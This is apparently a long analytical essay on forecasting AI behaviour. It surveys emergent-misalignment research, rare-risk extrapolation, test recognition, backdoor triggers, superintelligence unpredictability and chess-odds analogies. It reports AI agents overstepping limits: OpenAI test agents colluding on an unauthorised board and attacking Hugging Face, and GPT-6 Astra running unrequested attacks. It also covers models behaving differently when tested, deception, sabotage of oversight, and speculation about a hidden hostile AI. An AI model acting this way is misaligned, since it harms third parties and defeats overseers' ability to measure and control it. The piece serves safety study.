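A forecaster who knows these results can do better than the survey's respondents. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, so a developer who only skims the training data could miss the more harmful errors.

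They got the same effect by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader rewards the bad ones. But when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. Anthropic ran a similar experiment, which Evans described to 80,000 Hours, using a setup close to its normal training with some coding tasks that the model could cheat on. That model did develop many unrelated bad behaviours. A forecaster can therefore expect a model that learns to cheat to behave somewhat worse in other ways, but can't tell from these two results how far the bad behaviour will spread.

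It is also unclear how training on text written by people will affect a model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found web documents about villains and domination that were linked to the misaligned character inside the models. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers derived from them did. Yet Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, caused broad misalignment by training models on answers that people had posted on a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The two studies' results may differ because the forum's text was already in the form of questions and answers.

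Small details of the data can matter as much as their subject. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Some patterns have held across different models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misbehaviour spreads further from tasks the original model had learned well than from those it found hard. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), when misbehaviour spreads from one given field to another, the rates in the two fields are related by roughly the same line across model families and sizes. The line is straight if both rates are converted to positions on a bell curve, where 50%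 becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains small models to give bad medical advice. Those that give it 50% of the time also give bad financial advice 16% of the time, and those that reach 84% on medicine reach 31% on finance. On the converted scale, medicine rises from 0 to 1 and finance from −1 to −0.5, so the slope is one half. A larger model that gives bad medical advice 98% of the time, or 2 on the scale, should then be at 0 for finance, which is 50%. The developer can make this prediction only if she has measured the line for that pair of fields. In 2024 nobody had thought to measure one from Python code to opinions about Hitler, so nobody could have used this method to predict how training on the first would affect the second.

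Forecasting is harder before any training has taken place. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicted a 23.2% rate of one unintended behaviour in a model with 32 billion weights, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change, while searching the data for telltale words or meanings predicted 0%. In timed comparisons on smaller models, it took between about a tenth and a quarter as long as training. That training took at most two hours on a single processor, so for a job of this size a developer might as well train a copy and test it.

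Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions would bring out the misbehaviour. They recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a question, before fine-tuning it on bad examples. From these they predicted how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance. Even at 50%, the typical error is only about 29% smaller than from guessing the average score for every question (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). The predictor also has to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. It can help a developer decide what to test next, but the developer still has to fine-tune the model and test it first.

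Activations can also reveal signs of misalignment after training. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona", that was stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In some cases the pattern showed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the models' sampled answers did. Haseeb and Tahir found that three of the five most influential components were the same in all three of their models, though they checked the effect on behaviour with only nine prompts. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, found only limited evidence of stable internal signs. Finding such a sign is a good reason to run more tests, but its absence is only weak evidence that a model will behave well.

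### Equal rates of different misbehaviour

Suppose two candidate models for the airline each misbehave in 5% of test conversations. One makes up refund rules, and the other insults passengers. The airline would need different safeguards for each, and it couldn't choose them from the 5% figure alone.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight public models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and made-up facts. They used 3,202 test items and left out those on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment on Betley's original questions often had very different rates of each kind of misbehaviour.

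The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone did not cause the misbehaviour. But they trained each model only once on each dataset, and results can vary between random seeds, so some of the differences between profiles may be due to chance.

Even the overall rate depends on how the answers are judged. Most of these studies use another language model as the judge, and Domingues and colleagues cite work in which different judges or cut-offs gave substantially different rates for the same answers. A forecast that "5% of answers will be misaligned" can be scored only if it specifies the questions, the judge and the cut-off.

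### From a thousand test queries to a hundred thousand

Tests before release cover far fewer queries than real use. A developer who tries 1,000 queries and sees no bad answer still has to forecast what will happen over 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the 1,000.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that has produced only good answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The forecast takes four steps:

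1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that will turn up in a larger number, and convert the result back into a probability.

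If p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, the straight line amounts to

−ln p(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k come from the fit. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p therefore shrinks by the same factor. Statisticians have long used this type of law for extremes such as the highest flood in a century.

Suppose the developer's most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and her most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has gone from 6 to 5, so every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 5/6:

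| Rarity of the query | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |

Among 100,000 queries, then, she should expect the worst to have an elicitation probability of about 3 in 10,000. (In practice she would fit the line to ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.) If one passenger sends that query once, it will almost certainly do no harm, but if the wording spreads and 10,000 passengers send it, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 97%.

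Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from small batches and checked them against much larger batches. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the single worst query, using four models and batches of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were within a factor of ten. Only 34% were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer deciding whether to release a model would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

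A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some misses were far wider. The average error in the worst-query test was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The ten highest scores depend heavily on which queries are in the batch, so the developer should repeat the fit on several batches to see how much the forecast changes.

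### Measuring rare answers

The method depends on measuring very small probabilities. To avoid drawing a great many samples, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick but ignores every other way of giving the same information.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can miss by looking at a single answer. The team gave five public models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round the models' safety training. For each request, they first took the answer built from the model's most probable words, then sampled 10,000 answers.

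| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks about as safe as Phi-4 on the usual test, but after 10,000 attempts it has answered nearly three times as many of the harmful requests.

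Drawing 10,000 samples for every query takes too much compute, so Angell and colleagues use a method from the statistics of rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If a tenth of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give those answers, the original's risk of giving a harmful answer is about one in 10,000. With this method they could estimate risks of that size from 500 samples. If they had drawn 500 samples from the original instead, there would have been about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

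They also found that innocent rewording of a query can change its risk by several powers of ten. An airline that tests "I want my money back" therefore learns little about the risk from "Please refund me". It has to estimate the risk over many wordings, so it again faces Jones's problem of making predictions about queries it hasn't seen.

Sometimes a forecaster has only a single run to study. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which may contain signs of what they will do next. Evans told 80,000 Hours that misaligned models sometimes reveal their misalignment in this reasoning, even writing out a plan to deceive the user, but not always. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), Levy, Goldberg and Stickland trained programs called Behavior Forecasters to use the reasoning without having to assume that it is accurate.

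Each forecaster starts as a copy of the model it has to predict. It is then trained on thousands of that model's runs to predict either whether the model would give the same answer again or which parts of the prompt the answer depended on. The correct values for training and testing come from running the model ten times on each prompt, and ten more times with each part removed. Using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, the trained forecasters predicted both better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from reading the same reasoning, so the reasoning contains information that a capable reader misses.

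This could let the airline pass doubtful cases to a human at little expense. If the forecaster gives a decision only a 60% chance of being repeated, an employee should review it. But Levy and colleagues tested models of 2 and 7 billion weights on mathematics, fact-checking and logic puzzles, not on airline decisions. A model that would repeat its answer every time may also be repeating a mistake or a lie, which the forecaster isn't designed to detect.

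### When the test isn't like the job

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, which is almost never quite true for an airline. Volunteers who try out the model in May are more patient than stranded passengers in December. Such a difference between the situations in which a system was tested and those in which people use it is called *distribution shift*. They also consider only attackers who don't adapt, but a passenger who gets a refusal can try another approach.

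Some kinds of query may be too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from a travel agent's software and has an unusual format. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while 100,000 real queries will include about ten. If the test includes none and the model handles that format badly, the ten worst test queries won't show the problem, and the fitted line will miss it. Evans gives a real example of the effect of format in his talk. Every version of the model that his team tested gave more misaligned answers when they put the same questions into the format of a coding task.

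More testing would eventually turn up the travel agent, but it helps much less if the model can recognise tests, as models increasingly can. Suppose a model grants undeserved refunds to 1% of the passengers it thinks are real but only 0.01% of those it thinks are testers, and it never mistakes a real passenger for a tester. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 1% ≈ 0.21%, about a fifth of the true rate. If it recognises 99%, she will measure about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make her estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

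The experiment with a trigger shows that training can produce such a split. Betley's team taught a model to write insecure code only when the trigger appeared, and its other misbehaviour then appeared only with the trigger. Tests without the trigger would have missed it. Domingues and colleagues cite later work in which attempts to cure emergent misalignment left models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts. Any difference between test and use that a model can detect could work as a trigger, though neither result involves a model that spotted a test by itself.

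A developer can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real conversations and by continuing to measure after release. She can also study the model's internal mechanisms, and Barez and colleagues cite possible deception as one reason to do this in addition to testing behaviour. None of these methods measures how often the model recognises her tests.

### Two checks from 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

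Earlier tests had given good warning of the ability. In February, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability, a rating it gave as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). But the company evidently hadn't expected its agents to leave the exercise. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

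This would have been hard to predict from tests of single agents, even if they had measured the right tendency. Jones and colleagues calculate the total risk from many queries by multiplying the chances that each one goes well, which treats the answers as independent. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 0.1% chance of joining an attack, about one would join, and the chance of 700 doing so would be practically zero. But agents that read one another's messages aren't independent, because one agent's idea can reach all the others. A forecaster therefore has to test the group as well as its members.

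METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they had clearly recognised that they were being tested, and they attacked a real company anyway. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, so a forecaster can't correct for it simply by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one. The harm also occurred before release, during the test meant to measure the risk.

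In the second case, tests found the problem before release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A forecaster who had seen both figures should have expected the next model to have trouble staying within its task, unless OpenAI had changed its training to prevent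 this. She couldn't have predicted from them whether such a change would work, or how often the next model would overstep in ordinary jobs with the safeguards on.

Nobody will find out how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped in public use unless OpenAI releases it after all. If developers hold back the models that do worst in tests, the record of released models will contain mostly those that did well. Forecasters will then have few cases for checking how often a bad test result is followed by trouble after release, though they can still check this for good results.

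## When the system is more capable than the forecaster

The forecasts so far have concerned systems whose work people can still check. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that forecasting would break down once somebody created a mind more intelligent than any human. Such a mind would drive progress itself and could build even more intelligent successors in less time. Vinge expected this mind to be created between 2005 and 2030, and called its creation a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers, who try to imagine the future in detail, already felt "an opaque wall" across the future.

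Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Campbell had a point, because a novelist has to supply the character's actual words and plans, but a forecaster often needs to predict only the outcome.

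Vinge makes a forecast of this kind in his own essay. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of their time. He has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He can argue this without saying what the advice would be.

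### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned this into a general answer to Vinge. In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*, he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". This is the Vingean uncertainty mentioned earlier, and chess is the standard example because chess players have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

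E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91 and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. A forecaster who knows both ratings can be nearly sure of the result without knowing how to play chess.

She can't predict any of the moves from the ratings alone. Even if she studies the stronger player and learns to guess each move with a 50% chance of being right, her chance of guessing all the moves in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion (0.5⁴⁰). She also can't infer a style of play from a rating, because weakening a program until it wins as often as an amateur doesn't make it play like one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human games with the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, limited to various depths of search. The limited versions matched the human moves only 33% to 41% of the time, and they all matched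 strong players better than weak ones.

A forecaster can predict a result better than she can predict the moves that produce it. Arbital illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a forecaster who knows nothing about chess can give each a 5% chance and be perfectly calibrated. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

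She should also react differently to surprising moves from the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and she should expect her game to go worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad move at random. The rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out, so a strong player's choice is evidence about consequences the forecaster can't calculate.

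The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* extends the point to the whole world. Its answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* is that smarter AIs' actions are harder to predict but their results are easier to predict, because they will reach whatever outcome they were steering toward. This is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the outcome. It also doesn't support any particular route there, including the one in the book's story of human extinction.

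### What the forecast needs

The chess forecast works because the forecaster knows the *goal* (to win), the *arena* (a board with fixed rules) and the *gap* in skill, which other people have measured over many games. Each of these supports a different part of the forecast, and she loses that part if she doesn't know it.

Suppose the forecaster doesn't know the program's goal. A program as strong as Deep Blue could have been set to lose as quickly as possible, and its 800-point advantage would then help it lose. If she thinks the program is equally likely to be trying to win or lose, the formula gives her an expected score of one half, however large the rating gap.

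Smaller mistakes about the goal matter too. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that volunteers have adapted to play with some of its own pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program often allowed early draws by repetition when the opening had gone well for the human, because it was set to assume that every opponent was strong enough to score 50%. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on. As a result, the program performed at a rating of 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall. A forecaster who assumed that it would always play for a win would have overestimated its results against the weaker players.

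Arbital suggests inferring an agent's unknown goal from the results of its past actions. If those actions all had one result in common, the agent may be aiming at it and may bring it about again. This is the same kind of extrapolation as predicting dispositions from tests, and it fails in the same way if the agent behaves differently once conditions change. A forecaster could also predict that the agent will use means that would serve almost any goal (instrumental convergence).

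When it is unclear where a system can act, the forecaster may not recognise a winning move. Tic-tac-toe is so simple that a perfect program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that every game takes place inside the real world. If the program could somehow reach the internet, it might pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face similarly went outside their exercise.

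An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't think of all the options it might use. Arbital calls the uncontainability strong when people wouldn't recognise a successful plan even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't be able to tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics. An agent that is no smarter than people may still surprise them by searching among options they tend to overlook.

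If nobody has measured the gap in skill, the forecaster can't reliably estimate the result. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to be 200 Elo points weaker than its human opponents or 600 points stronger. The expected scores are 0.24 and 0.97, which average about 0.60, so her forecast is only slightly more informative than a coin toss. Most fields have no scale for measuring the gap. Nobody has developed an Elo rating for running a country, and a chess rating of 3500 doesn't show whether a program can book a flight.

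### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that people can't predict a superintelligence. His proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

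The argument that predicting a system requires matching its ability fails when the forecaster can run a copy of it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes nearly the same argument about chess programs but says that their designers can't predict the exact moves "without machine aid". In a comment below the entry, a reader objects that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. The reader admits this would take far too long, but a second computer running the same program could do it in time. Its owner would know the next move without having become any better at chess. Developers predict a model's behaviour in much the same way when they test a copy before release. But nobody can do this for a system that doesn't exist yet, and a copy only helps if the forecaster can reproduce the situation the original will face.

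The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. To reach the contradiction, the person must be able to predict all the decisions, because being smarter overall doesn't mean making a different choice every time. A superintelligence that wants to give the right answer to 7 × 8 will say 56. The proof is therefore compatible with a forecaster who gets 99.9% of decisions right and misses only those that require superior intelligence. (Those might, of course, be the ones that matter most.)

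Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He suggests that surprise should grow with the difference in intelligence between the system and the forecaster, but a forecaster could use this rule only where she can measure that difference.

But he goes too far in concluding that unpredictability will forever rule out AI that is 100% safe. Guaranteeing a result doesn't always require predicting decisions. If the airline's payment system rejects every refund above $50, the airline knows that no single refund will exceed $50, whatever the agent decides. The guarantee fails if the agent can change the payment system or persuade an employee to change it, but in that case the airline was wrong about what the agent could do.

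Yampolskiy also quotes two replies to Vinge. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that people could still exclude some futures because they would break the laws of physics. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that its makers could shape its values, and that the world would then settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each the best possible by some plausible set of values. Nielsen's method leaves many futures open, though it works whatever the system's goal is. Bostrom's prediction about end states is much more specific, but it depends on the makers giving the system the values they intend, which today's training methods can't ensure.

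### The argument from computability

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue for a similar conclusion, that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Their argument relies on *undecidability*. A question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly, in a finite time, for every program.

To see why "Will this program ever cause harm?" is undecidable, suppose somebody has written a checker that answers correctly for every program. An opponent can then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops immediately if the answer is "harm", and causes harm if the answer is "no harm". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about all programs. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

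The result relies on a program designed to defeat the checker, so it doesn't show that anyone would fail to check a program written for another purpose. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely from its source code. The question also can't be undecidable for a single program. The program either will cause harm or won't, so one of two procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", gives the right answer, and the hard part is finding out which one.

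Undecidability also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas a language model limited to 1,000 tokens per reply always stops. A developer who fixes the random numbers can run it on a query and read exactly what it will write. But there are too many possible queries to run them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ queries only ten tokens long. She can reduce this problem by sampling queries and extrapolating to rarer ones.

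Two of Alfonseca's co-authors, Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, state the limit differently in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, writing that nobody can verify that a piece of code will always behave well "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior". But people can prove things about simple programs without running them, and running a complicated program shows only what it does in the situations that come up. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser scale even though there is no shortcut to their exact details. The coarser scale is enough for a forecaster who cares about the airline's yearly losses.

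### What superior skill can't overcome

Yudkowsky's answer can lead forecasters to overestimate a system, since even a very intelligent one will not always get its way. Heninger and Johnson argue in *superintelligence is not omniscience* that the world limits some abilities. Their main example is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000), and measurements a million times more precise by 20. At present, forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess from historical averages.

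They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which might make people harder to manipulate over long periods. This is more speculative, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects what a person does.

Commenters on the post replied that intelligent agents don't have to predict a chaotic system to cope with it. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they build houses that will withstand it, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Another commenter objected that we can't tell from the existence of a ceiling how close humans are to it. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually capable people at a hundred times human speed would be far more capable than us, even though it wouldn't be omniscient.

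I think both objections refute the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level, though chaos still imposes a limit. Some commenters agreed that steering a chaotic system requires continual correction. A forecast that an AI will decide an election two years away with one well-chosen sentence is therefore much less plausible than a forecast that it will do so by intervening repeatedly until election day.

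There is also some evidence that people often forecast less accurately than is possible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who considered long-term political forecasting practically impossible. It then describes a tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. The tournament mostly doesn't test Kahneman and Klein's claim, which was about longer periods, but it shows that ordinary forecasters missed something that others could find.

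Missing information also limits a system. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) divides predictive ability into accurate calculation, speed, prior beliefs and data. A system can rewrite itself to calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, and faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Better data has to come from outside. He concludes that worry about a sudden explosion of intelligence is misplaced, though he concedes that his argument isn't decisive. The argument applies best to a system that can only think. An agent with a web browser and a budget can look for data and rent hardware, so its owner has to consider what it can get access to.

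Thinking faster doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for physical processes. Suppose a research project consists of ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in under half a minute, but unless it finds a way to do without the cells, the project still takes two months. That makes the project six times faster overall.

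### Chess without a queen

A starting disadvantage is easier to measure, because chess players have long given weaker opponents "odds" by removing some of their own pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish 14. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which would give him about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it played without two bishops, they were about even, and when it played without a rook, he needed about 50 games to win once. He concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome.

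That conclusion is probably right, but Stockfish was a poor choice for finding out how large the imbalance has to be. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and against such an opponent a player without a queen has no good moves. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the effect on a version of Leela playing without its queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins when the search assumes a fallible opponent |
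|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more calculation eventually made the program worse, because it found the perfect replies to its own traps and stopped setting them. Joshi's method stops improving the imagined opponent after a certain point, while the program keeps improving its own moves.

Versions of Leela built for odds games do far better than Stockfish did. The forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports a survey of games in which Leela played White without its queen and each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. According to the survey, an opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even. That is more than 1,500 points above titotal's Lichess rating for fast games, although he would do better with more time. In another challenge, played at a similar speed, Leela gave up its queen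 for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried it and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14.

Thinking time makes a large difference. At the Jerusalem tournament, Leela played without a rook against people who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 0.71. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over the opponents' average rating of 2166, which gives the performance rating of 2321. In fast games against top grandmasters, with the same rook missing, its performance rating was 2909. Leela Chess Zero concludes that the extra time was worth about 600 points to the humans. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different people,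 but a forecast based only on fast games would have been badly wrong about slow ones.

Even in chess, how much skill extra resources can make up for also depends on who receives them. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela odds programs, estimated that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway (quoted by titotal).

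Some of these figures probably overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, suggests that people who keep winning get bored and leave, while people who keep losing try again. The Jerusalem games were a stricter test because they offered prize money. With a large enough handicap, even a near-beginner can win. One commenter on that analysis, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

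It is hard to say what would correspond to a queen in a conflict between people and an AI. titotal notes that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side. He adds that people might begin with an advantage much larger than one piece, for example if they discovered a hostile AI early. A reader replied that a hostile AI would try not to be discovered until it had secured its victory. The size of the handicap would then depend on the gap in skill, whereas chess players agree on it before the game.

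### What a forecaster may claim

Before using a system's superior skill as evidence, a forecaster should write down what she knows about the system's goal, the domain it will act in, and the skill gap, taking any handicap into account.

| Goal | Arena | Gap | What she may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Simple enough to solve completely | Any | The result, and the move wherever only one is best |
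| Known | Closed, with known rules | Measured under similar conditions | A probability for the result, but not the moves |
| Known | Closed, with known rules | Large but not measured | The system will probably succeed, with no precise figure |
| Known | Open | Not measured | The direction in which the system will push, and results that physical limits rule out |
| Unknown | Closed, with known rules | Measured | The system can probably get the result it aims for, but not which result that is |
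| Unknown | Open | Not measured | Physical limits, and perhaps some means that would serve almost any goal |

Forecasts that a superintelligence would defeat humanity nearly always involve an open arena and a capability gap that nobody has measured. Chess gives the forecaster good reason to reject the common reassurance that people would be safe because nobody can describe the moves that would beat them. But she can't use the Elo formula's 0.99 here, because that figure is based on the results of many games, and there are no comparable contests to count.

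## When the system's goals are unknown

To predict that the stronger chess program will win, a forecaster has to know that it is trying to win. With a new AI, she would have to infer the goal. She can't do that from its behaviour alone, because what an agent does depends on how well it reasons as well as on its goal.

### The same behaviour from different goals

Suppose the airline's agent can offer passengers on a cancelled flight either a refund or a voucher. Refunds are better for the passengers, and vouchers are cheaper for the airline. The agent always offers a voucher. At least four explanations fit:

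| What the agent wants | How it reasons | What it will offer once its developers correct its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| To save the airline money | Well | Vouchers |
| To help passengers | Badly, because it thinks vouchers suit them better | Refunds |
| To cost the airline money | Backwards, always choosing what serves its goal worst | Refunds |
| Nothing | It doesn't reason, it repeats a habit | Vouchers, unless the new training changes the habit |

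All four explanations agree about what the agent does now, but they lead to different forecasts for a more capable version.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by a *reward function*, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. They were writing about how a machine might infer human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent.

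Watching the agent for longer doesn't solve the problem. The proof assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and even she can't work out the goal. (She wouldn't need it to predict the agent as it is now, but she would need it to predict what the agent will do when it reasons better.)

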